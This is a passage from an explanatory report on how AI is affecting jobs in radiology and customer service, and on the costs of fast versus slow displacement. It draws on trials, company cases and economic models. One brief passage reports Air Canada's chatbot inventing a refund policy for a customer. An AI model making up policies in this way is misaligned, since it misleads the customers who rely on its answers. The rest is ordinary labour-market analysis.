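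The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* projects 3% more radiologist jobs in 2035 than in 2025, the same growth as for all occupations. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) projects 26% to 40% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023. This second projection counts only radiologists entering and leaving the field, so it would be the same even if AI were about to halve demand.

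### Reading scans is only part of the job

Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching together took more of their time. If AI halved the time such a radiologist spent interpreting images, it would free 18% of the working day, enough to handle about 22% more patients.

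That average is old and hides large differences between radiologists. One reader of Mousa's essay replied that many radiologists now work from home and hardly ever meet a patient. The share who do no interventional work (treating patients with small instruments guided by scans) rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). A radiologist who reads scans for 90% of the day could handle about 82% more of them if AI halved the reading time. The job is therefore becoming easier to automate for at least some radiologists.

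AI has not yet come close to halving the reading time. Mousa explains that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. In Imaging Technology News's *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every suspicious spot it marks. Other tools save time, including one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But in 2024 only about half of American radiologists used AI at all. AI didn't reduce the number of jobs partly because it hadn't yet changed the work very much.

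### Faster scans and rising demand

Radiologists' productivity had already risen sharply once, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, it rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, according to a study that Mousa cites. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans because results came back sooner, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

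Whether a gain like this raises or lowers the number of radiologists depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose 100 radiologists read a million scans a year, or 10,000 each. AI then lets each of them read 12,500, and the price of a scan falls in proportion, by 20%. If the elasticity is constant, the standard formula is:

```
scans wanted        = 1,000,000 × 1.25^elasticity
radiologists needed = scans wanted / 12,500
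```

| Price elasticity of demand | Scans wanted | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118,000 | 89 |
| 1.0 | 1,250,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,398,000 | 112 |

An elasticity above one is enough for AI to create jobs for radiologists only if reading is the whole cost of a scan. A hospital also pays for the scanner, the building and the technologist who operates the machine. If the radiologist's work makes up a fifth of the price, the same productivity gain cuts the price by only 4%. At an elasticity of 1.5, patients and their doctors then want 1,063,000 scans, and the hospital needs 85 radiologists. The elasticity would have to be about 5.5 to keep all 100 employed.

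Shorter waits can raise demand, as they did when hospitals gave up film, so demand could grow more than the lower cost alone implies. Even so, cheaper reading alone probably doesn't explain why radiology jobs grew. Demand was also rising for other reasons. If those reasons added 25% to the number of scans in the example, the hospital would need 106 radiologists despite the AI.

A shortage of other staff can also limit demand. A faster reading does little to help a patient who is still waiting for a technologist to take the scan. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

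### An ageing population

Older people need more scans, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects ageing to be the main reason that employment of doctors grows. But ageing raises demand slowly. Researchers expect demand for imaging to grow by between 17% (for MRI) and 25% (for CT) by 2055, according to the American College of Radiology. That is less than 1% a year, even including population growth. Radiology caseloads rose much faster, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez.

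Most of the recent growth must therefore have other causes. More Americans have health insurance, and doctors have found more uses for scans. The American College of Radiology says that inappropriate imaging is still widespread, so some of the extra work may not help patients.

### Rules that require a doctor

American hospitals have little to gain from a system that reads scans without a doctor, because they would struggle to get paid for those readings. Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

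The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, also holds software that works without a doctor to a stricter standard than assistive tools. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as a similar product already on the market. The maker of a system that works without a doctor must also prove that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Mousa adds that a company may need new approval each time it retrains a model, which keeps the products in hospitals behind the best AI.

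Insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer offers a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

### A limited supply of trainees

Congress capped Medicare-funded training posts at 1996 levels, as *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains. Hospitals that want more trainees have to find the money elsewhere, and training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

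The limited supply of radiologists helps to explain their high pay and the unfilled vacancies, and it protects the people already in the profession. But it can't create demand for radiologists, and it has probably held down the number of jobs. A federal forecast projects that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. If that is right, AI could raise every radiologist's output by about 11% before there were more radiologists than the country needed. Until then, patients would wait less, and the only effect on radiologists might be slower growth in pay.

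### What AI can do now

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its final results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

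Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, almost exactly the reduction expected from a design that sent about nine scans in ten to one reader instead of two. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they also found 29% more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped.

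The final paper covers interval cancers, which appear between screenings and may have been missed at the earlier one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay (2026). That is 12% fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that AI made screening no worse.

A person still read every scan in the Swedish trial. But under a proposal from a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway, AI would read each scan first and pass only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, which could cut human reading by about 70%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that this would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

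The FDA has cleared a few systems to work without a doctor. The best known, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It can be used only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor. Its maker covers the clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake while the clinic is following the instructions. The liability problem can therefore be solved, at least when the task is narrow enough for a company to accept the risk.

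Some hospital managers want to move much faster. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* answers that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. Large new models that handle many kinds of scan could settle this disagreement sooner than the older single-purpose tools would have.

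### Whether other jobs will follow the same path

Radiology may be a poor guide to other occupations because few have so much protection, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others cite it as proof that AI changes jobs without destroying them. The reader who disputed Mousa's figure on reading time also thought that regulation and payment rules mattered more than rising demand, and expected software developers, who lack those protections, to fare differently.

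The insurance claims handlers in the earlier example clearly have only one of radiology's five advantages. Their work includes more than reading forms, so AI might at first leave them with plenty to do, but better AI would weaken that advantage. Cheaper claims processing doesn't lead to more car crashes. An insurer can usually decide for itself whether a person must approve a payment, and it can train a new handler in months.

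Mousa cites content moderation as an example of what can happen without such protection. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Herpfer gives a contrasting example: accountants moved into more complex work after spreadsheets took over their calculations, though the number of accounting clerks fell.

Legal protection can't fully explain why radiology jobs grew, though. For most of the past decade, few systems could have replaced a radiologist even if the law had allowed it. A model's accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. One program misidentified surgical staples as bleeding. Failures like these can protect jobs in other occupations too, even without a law.

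Radiology also differs from the AI-exposed occupations in which employers have hired fewer young people. O'Donnell and Jones worry that AI may be "eliminating the way in" by taking over the routine work beginners learn from. That hasn't yet happened in radiology, where the number of trainees rose by 23% between 2010 and 2024. But future radiologists need formal training posts whether or not hospitals need the extra help, whereas a firm can cut its graduate intake as soon as AI does the junior work.

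### Did the rules work as a brake?

These rules were meant to protect patients rather than jobs, but they worked as a brake because hospitals still needed doctors to make the readings. Companies went on developing radiology AI, and the FDA had cleared more than 700 products by 2025. Payment decides which tools become common, and *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that hospitals buy AI to increase capacity because they are short of radiologists.

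It is much harder to say how many jobs the rules saved, because a rule that requires a doctor has little effect while hospitals need the doctor anyway. The first serious test of the rules will come when a machine can read many scans safely alone and managers like Katz can save money by using it. Radiology shows that such rules can coexist with rapid AI development, but it doesn't yet show how well they hold up under strong pressure to replace people.

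Early software for reading mammograms is a good reason for caution. Medicare began paying radiologists extra to use it in 2001, about $7 a scan, and by 2010 they used it on about three-quarters of American mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Having a doctor check the scans did not always help, because some doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

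American patients may be losing out. Some centres have had backlogs of months, according to The New Republic. A rule that requires one doctor per scan would still let hospitals copy the Swedish method, in which a doctor always looks at the scan. But American clinics generally use one reader for each mammogram, so they have no second reader to remove and would save little labour. To save much more, they would have to let AI clear some scans alone, which the payment rules hinder.

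Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and double reading finds 600 cancers. If the Norwegian result held, the proposed method would miss about 16 of those cancers and spare radiologists roughly 140,000 of their 200,000 readings. They could use that time to clear backlogs for other patients, where delays may also lead to deaths. Whether patients would be better off depends on how long those backlogs are and on whether the software also catches cancers that people miss. A rule that a doctor must read every scan prevents hospitals from using the method even when it would help patients.

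Following Hinton's advice would have harmed patients too. If hospitals had taken no new trainees for five years after 2016, the country would now have more than 5,500 fewer radiologists, a loss of about 15% of the workforce. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Students face a similar choice today, but AI is better and they have to plan further ahead. Someone who starts training in 2027 will qualify in the early 2030s and, after a typical career of about 35 years, retire in the late 2060s.

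## Customer service: what AI has done to jobs so far

Customer service has hardly any of the protection from automation that radiology has. A company doesn't need a licence to let AI answer a customer's question about a late refund, so it can move its chats to AI as soon as it thinks the results are good enough. People who expect fast job loss therefore tend to point to call centres first.

The work also suits language models because it consists of text and speech, and companies have millions of recorded conversations from which a model can learn how good agents reply. Results are easy to measure too. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) lists the industry's standard measures as how long a conversation takes, whether it solves the problem, and whether the customer would recommend the agent. A manager can give AI a tenth of the chats for a month, compare the figures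 and decide about the rest. Open-ended work such as Epoch's research is much harder to check.

Employers have reasons beyond wages to automate. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. At the midpoint of that range, turnover adds about $9,000 a year to the cost of each job. Many companies also outsource the work, often abroad, and can reduce it by ordering less.

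### An early assistant for support agents

The best-known study of AI in customer service covers a much earlier generation of the technology. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT, the company gave many of them an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. During chats, it suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

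Agents received the assistant at different times, partly because only two people were available to train them. The economists could therefore compare how each agent's output changed after the assistant arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it.

With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

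Agents seemed to learn from the suggestions. When the software went down, those who had used it still did better than they had before they started using it. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit.

These results were good for the agents, but they don't show how the number of jobs changed. If customers had sent the same number of questions, a 15% rise in output would have let the company answer them with 13% fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, and they warned that firms might later build systems that replaced agents altogether. The company had trained its assistant on its best agents' conversations, so newcomers could use what those agents knew. Today's AI can use the same kind of records to answer customers directly.

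### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna began using such a system in early 2024. Its chatbot soon handled two-thirds of customer service chats, in 35 languages, and Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had needed an average of 3,000 agents and now needed just over 2,000. He expected the company to save $40 million that year.

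All of those agents worked for large outsourcing companies rather than Klarna, so Klarna could cut the work by roughly a quarter and truthfully report no layoffs. Any dismissals would have been at the outsourcing companies, possibly in another country.

The chatbot probably took the easiest questions. Siemiatkowski later told the newsletter Big Technology that the chatbot handled about 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people. That is about 1,600 requests per person, or around ten an hour. Before they had AI, the software company's agents solved about two problems an hour, and their chats averaged 40 minutes. A tech writer who tried Klarna's bot in 2024 found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person.

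In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality", and that it would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company had taken on only two freelance agents, in a pilot scheme, and still wasn't replacing employees who left. Many readers nevertheless took the announcement as proof that AI had failed. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines were wrong, and that the new hires would handle difficult conversations Klarna had previously outsourced, while the chatbot took on more work than the year before.

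Klarna's own workforce has shrunk from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000. Some of that drop had nothing to do with AI, because the company laid off about 800 people in 2022 when investors became more cautious. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year (Munis, 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). He thinks Klarna will still need people to deal with large retailers such as Nike.

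### Salesforce

Salesforce, a business software company, sells an AI agent called Agentforce that answers customers' questions, and uses it to support its own customers. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff*).

By February 2026 the company described the same events quite differently. In *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026), a spokesperson said that "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees". According to the spokesperson, it had moved people to other work, mostly in sales, and had not replaced some who left. The spokesperson also denied that unreliable AI had forced a retreat. Critics had pointed to a home security company where Agentforce sometimes failed to send a survey after a customer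 call, until ordinary software took over that step.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Salesforce says it redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers. If support lost 4,000 jobs and nobody was laid off, more than 3,000 of them must have ended through departures or transfers that the company hasn't described. Benioff may also have exaggerated. Salesforce had reason to advertise large savings while launching a product that promises them, and to soften its account once people began to associate the product with layoffs.

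In both versions, AI took over a lot of the work. Within months, Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, leaving nearly a million unresolved. Customer satisfaction was similar to that with human agents. The company now moves support staff into work such as helping customers set up software properly, so that fewer customers need support later. One engineer moved to contract renewals, where she could fix the technical problems that made customers want to leave. Moving staff is better than laying them off, but it requires other work that suits them, and an outsourcing firm that only answers phones has much less of it.

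### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The clearest reversal involved only 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank. In June 2025 the bank put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line, and the next month it announced that it would cut those jobs as a result. They were half of the 90 cuts described in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*.

The union said that calls were in fact increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed its decision, telling Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

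The union won because the bank had misjudged how much work there was. The union would have found it harder to defend the same jobs if the number of calls had really fallen sharply. The 45 jobs were also equivalent to only about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, so reversing the decision cost the bank little.

Commonwealth Bank has kept adding AI since then. In 2026 it decided to extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of help, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. In February it announced about 300 job cuts, mostly in technology, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*. The bank had just set up a retraining and redeployment programme, which the union had helped to shape. In November the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament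 about thousands of job cuts due to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

All three companies are using more AI in customer service than when they made their first announcements. But those announcements are a poor measure of job loss, because companies often commit to AI before they know what it can do for them. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova, 64% said that fear of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

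### Vacancies that never open

High turnover explains how so much work can move to AI with so few layoffs. A call centre with 1,000 agents and 60% annual turnover has to hire about 600 people a year to stay the same size. If AI lets it manage with 700 agents, it can shrink to that size by not hiring for a little over half a year, without dismissing anyone. The 300 jobs are lost through hires that never happen, which are as hard to see here as at the invented insurer.

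Shrinking this way is gentler on current staff, but it depends on enough of them quitting. Many agents who quit one call centre probably go to another, so if every centre stops hiring at once, more of them will stay in their jobs. An employer in a hurry to shrink may then turn to layoffs. AI can also lower turnover, as it did among new agents in the study of the software company.

Outsourcing makes job losses even harder to track. If a bank in Ohio cancels its contract with a call centre in Manila, it lays off nobody in Ohio. American law could restrict the bank's use of AI for its American customers, but a limit on layoffs at the bank would not protect the agents in Manila.

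### Whole countries

National figures show no drop as sudden as the one Klarna described. The United States has nearly three million customer service representatives. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their number would fall by 5%, or about 140,000 jobs, between 2023 and 2033. It still expected hundreds of thousands of openings a year, almost all to replace people who leave. That decline would be slow even for a 20-year transition, but the forecast dates from before most companies had any experience with AI that answers customers on its own.

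If all American employers needed a quarter fewer agents, as Klarna did, around 700,000 jobs would disappear. But Klarna isn't typical, because its customers already use an app and ask many similar questions about payments. A hospital or a small insurer may get fewer questions of any one kind and keep its records in several old systems.

The Philippines is more exposed, because outsourcing is one of its largest sources of office jobs. The industry's trade association counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024, more than the year before, although that total includes back-office staff as well as call-centre agents. Reuters reported in 2025 that outsourcing companies in India were still adding workers, but far more slowly than a few years earlier. Slower hiring would probably be the first effect of AI replacing agents in a business with high turnover, but it could also be the result of a pandemic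 boom ending.

Neither count covers 2026, when the technology improved a great deal. Sal Khan, who runs the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, has warned that AI agents could displace a large share of Philippine call-centre work in the future, according to *Sustaining human workforces in the AI era* (Pirie and Tang, 2026).

AI may have helped these countries at first. In the study of the software company, the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. American firms that had kept their phone lines at home because of complaints about language would have had less reason to keep them there. Some American agents may lose their jobs to people abroad who work with AI, a few years before AI takes over that work too. The 90 job cuts at Commonwealth Bank similarly combined automation and offshoring, and a job count can't easily separate the two.

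### Who could move to other work

The loss of a call-centre job does less harm if the person who held it, or would have held it, can easily find another. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how easily workers could find another job, for almost the whole American workforce. Their paper, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, is a joint study by Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

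They scored each occupation on four things that affect how well people recover from losing a job: savings, age, the population density of the places where its workers live, and how well their skills transfer to other jobs, with more weight on jobs that are growing. Age matters a great deal. After the 2008 recession, workers aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

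The researchers then compared these scores with exposure to AI. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in jobs with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers and lawyers. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, were in jobs with high exposure and a capacity to adapt in the bottom quarter. About 86% of them are women. They tend to live in smaller cities, college towns and state capitals, where offices employ many clerks.

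The largest occupations in this vulnerable group include 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and 965,000 receptionists and information clerks. Customer service representatives probably fall just outside the group, since they would be its largest occupation and Manning and colleagues don't name them among the examples. But receptionists do similar work, and a company that automates its phone line may soon need fewer of them too.

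An occupation's average score also doesn't show how much its workers differ. A 23-year-old who answers phones for a year before university would lose little if the job were automated, while a 57-year-old who has done it for two decades in a small town may never earn as much again. High turnover means many workers are like the first, but the people who stay longest are the ones a firm will eventually have to lay off.

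The scores may be too optimistic if AI spreads quickly. They rely on studies of people who lost jobs in one place while similar jobs survived elsewhere. A receptionist who loses her job today can apply to be an office clerk. If AI takes over both kinds of work in the same few years, most of the other jobs her skills suit will be disappearing too.

### Compared with radiology

Radiology jobs grew while AI improved, because demand rose, the law protected the jobs, and AI couldn't do most of the work. Customer service differs on nearly every point.

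| | Radiologists | Customer service agents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Medicare pays only if a physician makes the final reading | None for most enquiries |
| Demand when the work gets cheaper or faster | Doctors order more scans | Probably not many more enquiries |
| Turnover | About 2.5% leave the profession each year | About 60% leave their employer each year |
| Cost of an error | A missed cancer, and perhaps a malpractice claim | Usually a wrong answer that someone can correct |

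The turnover figures measure different things, since an agent who changes call centres is still an agent, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters.

Demand for customer service could grow a little, but this will create jobs only if people answer the extra enquiries. Customers who once gave up after 20 minutes on hold may call if they no longer have to wait, and a bot that speaks 35 languages will attract customers who never called before. But most people contact a company because something has gone wrong, and a company that learns from their complaints will try to prevent similar problems.

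Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and lost. Companies can therefore be liable for their customer service chatbots' mistakes, but many payouts of that size would still cost less than a call centre.

The best predictor of fast job loss is probably whether an employer can hand work to AI without anyone else's permission and fix mistakes cheaply afterwards. Such an employer can automate the easy cases before AI matches its staff at everything, leave the rest to people, and automate a few more with each new model. When demand is weak, the time saved leads to fewer jobs. High staff turnover lets a firm cut jobs quickly without the expense and bad publicity of layoffs, though it isn't a reason to automate faster in the same way.

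These features also vary within customer service. A wrong answer about a parcel is a nuisance, but a wrong answer on a bank's fraud line could empty someone's account. Banks will probably keep people on fraud lines for longer, even though both jobs have the same title in the statistics.

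## Whether fast job loss does more harm than slow job loss

If AI will eventually take over the same amount of work whether the change takes five years or 20, a slower transition saves no jobs in the end. David Autor thinks it still helps people, because they rarely move from one skilled occupation to another mid-career.

### Why slow change is cheaper

Autor said in the Issues in Science and Technology podcast interview *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* that a change of occupation is "usually generational". A lawyer, for example, would need years of education to become a computer scientist. A translator's daughter can choose data science, but that doesn't help the translator. When technology lowers the market value of people's expertise, the jobs they can get straight away are mostly ones almost anyone can learn quickly, such as cleaning or security work. Autor therefore expects most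 displaced workers to find jobs, but worse-paid ones.

If an occupation has 100 workers whose ages are spread evenly from 25 to 64, two or three of them retire each year. Retirements alone can then halve the occupation in 20 years, provided that employers replace nobody and young people train for something else. If it has to halve in five years, only about 12 people retire in that time, and another 38 have to find new work.

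Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that the labour market adjusts more slowly when a new technology needs skills very different from those used in the rest of the economy. Older workers don't move into it quickly, so the adjustment happens mainly as young people enter the workforce.

### The China shock

The best-known example of rapid job loss in recent American history is the China shock, the surge in Chinese imports around China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that American manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in seven years. He attributes an important part of that loss to China, but thinks the most labour-intensive factories would have declined anyway over a couple of decades. If he is right, Chinese competition mainly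 changed how fast those factories' jobs disappeared, which makes the episode unusually relevant to AI.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied records of individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, new jobs in other industries more than replaced the lost factory jobs in the places most exposed to Chinese imports. By 2019, employment in those places had risen by 2 percentage points, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*. But Autor and colleagues found that almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there, often in low-paid services.

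Most of the factory workers did not share in this recovery. They were more likely to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another area. Because so many of them stayed, the share of residents with a job remained low even as the number of jobs grew. Earlier research cited in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) found that the average worker who started out in an exposed industry lost half a year's pay in total from 1992 to 2007, compared with workers in other industries. Autor also told Mounk about a study that linked factory job losses from trade, but not other job losses, to higher death rates among young and middle-aged men.

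We can't fairly test the effect of speed because there was no slow version of the China shock to compare it with. Autor points out that the United States lost millions of clerical jobs over a few decades and nobody talks about a "great clerical shock". But clerical workers also lived all over the country, so speed was not the only difference from the China shock. The slow decline hurt workers too. In another study that Lehr and Restrepo use, people who had held routine jobs in 1985, including clerical ones, had fallen 16% behind similar workers in pay by 2007.

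Autor expects job losses from AI to be spread more evenly across the country than those from Chinese imports were, so fewer towns should lose their main source of income. He also expects AI to affect particular occupations rather than wipe out whole industries. But if AI takes over an occupation everywhere at once, moving to another town won't help workers find the same job.

### Pay after a layoff

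People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn permanently less than similar workers, according to research since the early 1990s that Autor and colleagues review. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives figures from a January 2024 US government survey that included 1,425 people who had lost a job.

| Age | Pay in the new job, compared with the old one | Share who left the labour force |
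|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 5% lower | 4% |
| 35–54 | 8% lower | 6% |
| 55–67 | 26% lower | 18% |

The pay figures include only people who were working again and leave out any raises they would have had in their old jobs, so the full loss is larger. The last column excludes people who were still looking for work.

A 60-year-old who loses her job in a slow transition may be no better off than one who loses it in a fast transition. But fewer people like her lose their jobs in a slow transition, because employers can cut more positions by not replacing people who retire. Those who do lose their jobs also compete with fewer others for training and vacancies. Research that Autor and colleagues cite supports this second effect. It finds that job loss does more lasting damage in a recession, when many people are looking for work at once.

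### A queue for retraining

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, built a model of this competition. The model combines an adoption curve, a flow of displaced workers, a retraining queue and a choice about whether to leave the labour force.

AI eventually does 35% of all work in the model, and a tenth of that adoption has already happened at the start. The rest follows an S-curve:

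```
share of adoption complete in year t  =  a  =  1 / (1 + 9 × e^(-speed × t))

workers displaced per year            =  automated share × speed × a × (1 - a)

peak displacement                     =  automated share × speed / 4
```

The 4 appears because displacement peaks when adoption is half complete, and a half times a half is a quarter. Faster adoption makes the peak taller and narrower, but the total displaced is still 31.5% of the workforce (the remaining nine-tenths of 35%).

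Levy Yeyati compares slower adoption, which takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% (a speed of 0.30), with faster adoption, which takes 4.4 years (a speed of 1).

| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year | 2.6% of the workforce | 8.75% of the workforce |
| Displaced in total | 31.5% of the workforce | 31.5% of the workforce |
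| Displaced workers who leave the labour force | 8.0% | 26.0% |

With an American labour force of about 170 million, about 4.5 million people a year would lose their jobs at the peak of the slow transition, and about 15 million at the peak of the fast one. Even the slow transition is severe, because its peak job loss in a single year is greater than the number of jobs American manufacturing lost in the seven years that Autor describes.

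**The queue.** Displaced workers need instructors, places on courses, job counselling and employers willing to take them on. Levy Yeyati combines all of this into one number for adjustment capacity and sets it at 2.6% of the workforce a year, the same as peak displacement in the slow transition. With no congestion, people would take about nine and a half months on average to retrain and find a job. With a queue, the number who succeed each year is:

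```
successes per year  =  capacity × (1 - e^(-1.26 × queue / capacity))
```

| People in the queue (share of the workforce) | Successes per year | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue for retraining from 5% to 10% of the workforce barely raises the number of people who get through it, so most of the extra people wait. At full capacity, the retraining system would need 12 years to retrain everyone displaced in the model. A 14.6-year transition allows roughly enough time for that, but a 4.4-year transition is too short.

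While they wait in the queue for a new job, workers sometimes get a chance to leave the labour force for good, usually through disability benefit or early retirement. They take it if it is worth more to them than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because a new job is further away. Staying is also less attractive when many retrained workers arrive at the same time, because this pushes down pay in the jobs they are moving into.

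Levy Yeyati uses evidence from the recession after 2007 to estimate how strongly people respond. Ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would give up looking for work from 9.3% to about 8.8%. He assumes a quarter of this effect is permanent.

In a workforce of 170 million, the rise from 8.0% to 26.0% would mean about 14 million people leaving the labour force for good instead of 4 million. The 8.0% is an input, because Levy Yeyati adjusted the model so that the slow transition would match the average exit rate in the 2024 survey. Only the increase under faster adoption is a prediction of the model.

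### How large the gains would have to be

Fast adoption also gives everyone the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much AI would have to raise productivity for the fast transition to be worth its extra costs. This is a lasting rise in output per worker once adoption is complete, not an annual increase.

The fast transition breaks even on market output if that rise is 12.0%. About 8.1 points of this make up for the work lost because people left the labour force. Another 3.8 points make up for time spent retraining and waiting, nearly all of it because the queue is longer.

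The break-even gain for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the pay they give up, using an experiment in which job applicants chose between different hours and wages. Only 42% of the loss from leaving work then counts:

```
42% × 8.1  +  3.8  =  7.2
```

He compares these thresholds with estimates based on a 2024 study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The upper estimate is a gain of 9.4% over ten years and the lower one is 4.1%. At the upper estimate, the fast transition is worthwhile when judged by welfare but not by market output. At the lower estimate, it is not worthwhile by either measure unless retraining capacity is plentiful. A third estimate, which uses workers' reports of the hours AI saves them, is only 1.4%.

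Halving the transition again, from 4.4 years to 2.2, is harder to justify because it would require a gain of 11.0% to break even on welfare, which is more than the OECD's upper estimate. The paper doesn't test transitions longer than 14.6 years, so it doesn't show whether 20 years would be better.

### The cost to others in the queue

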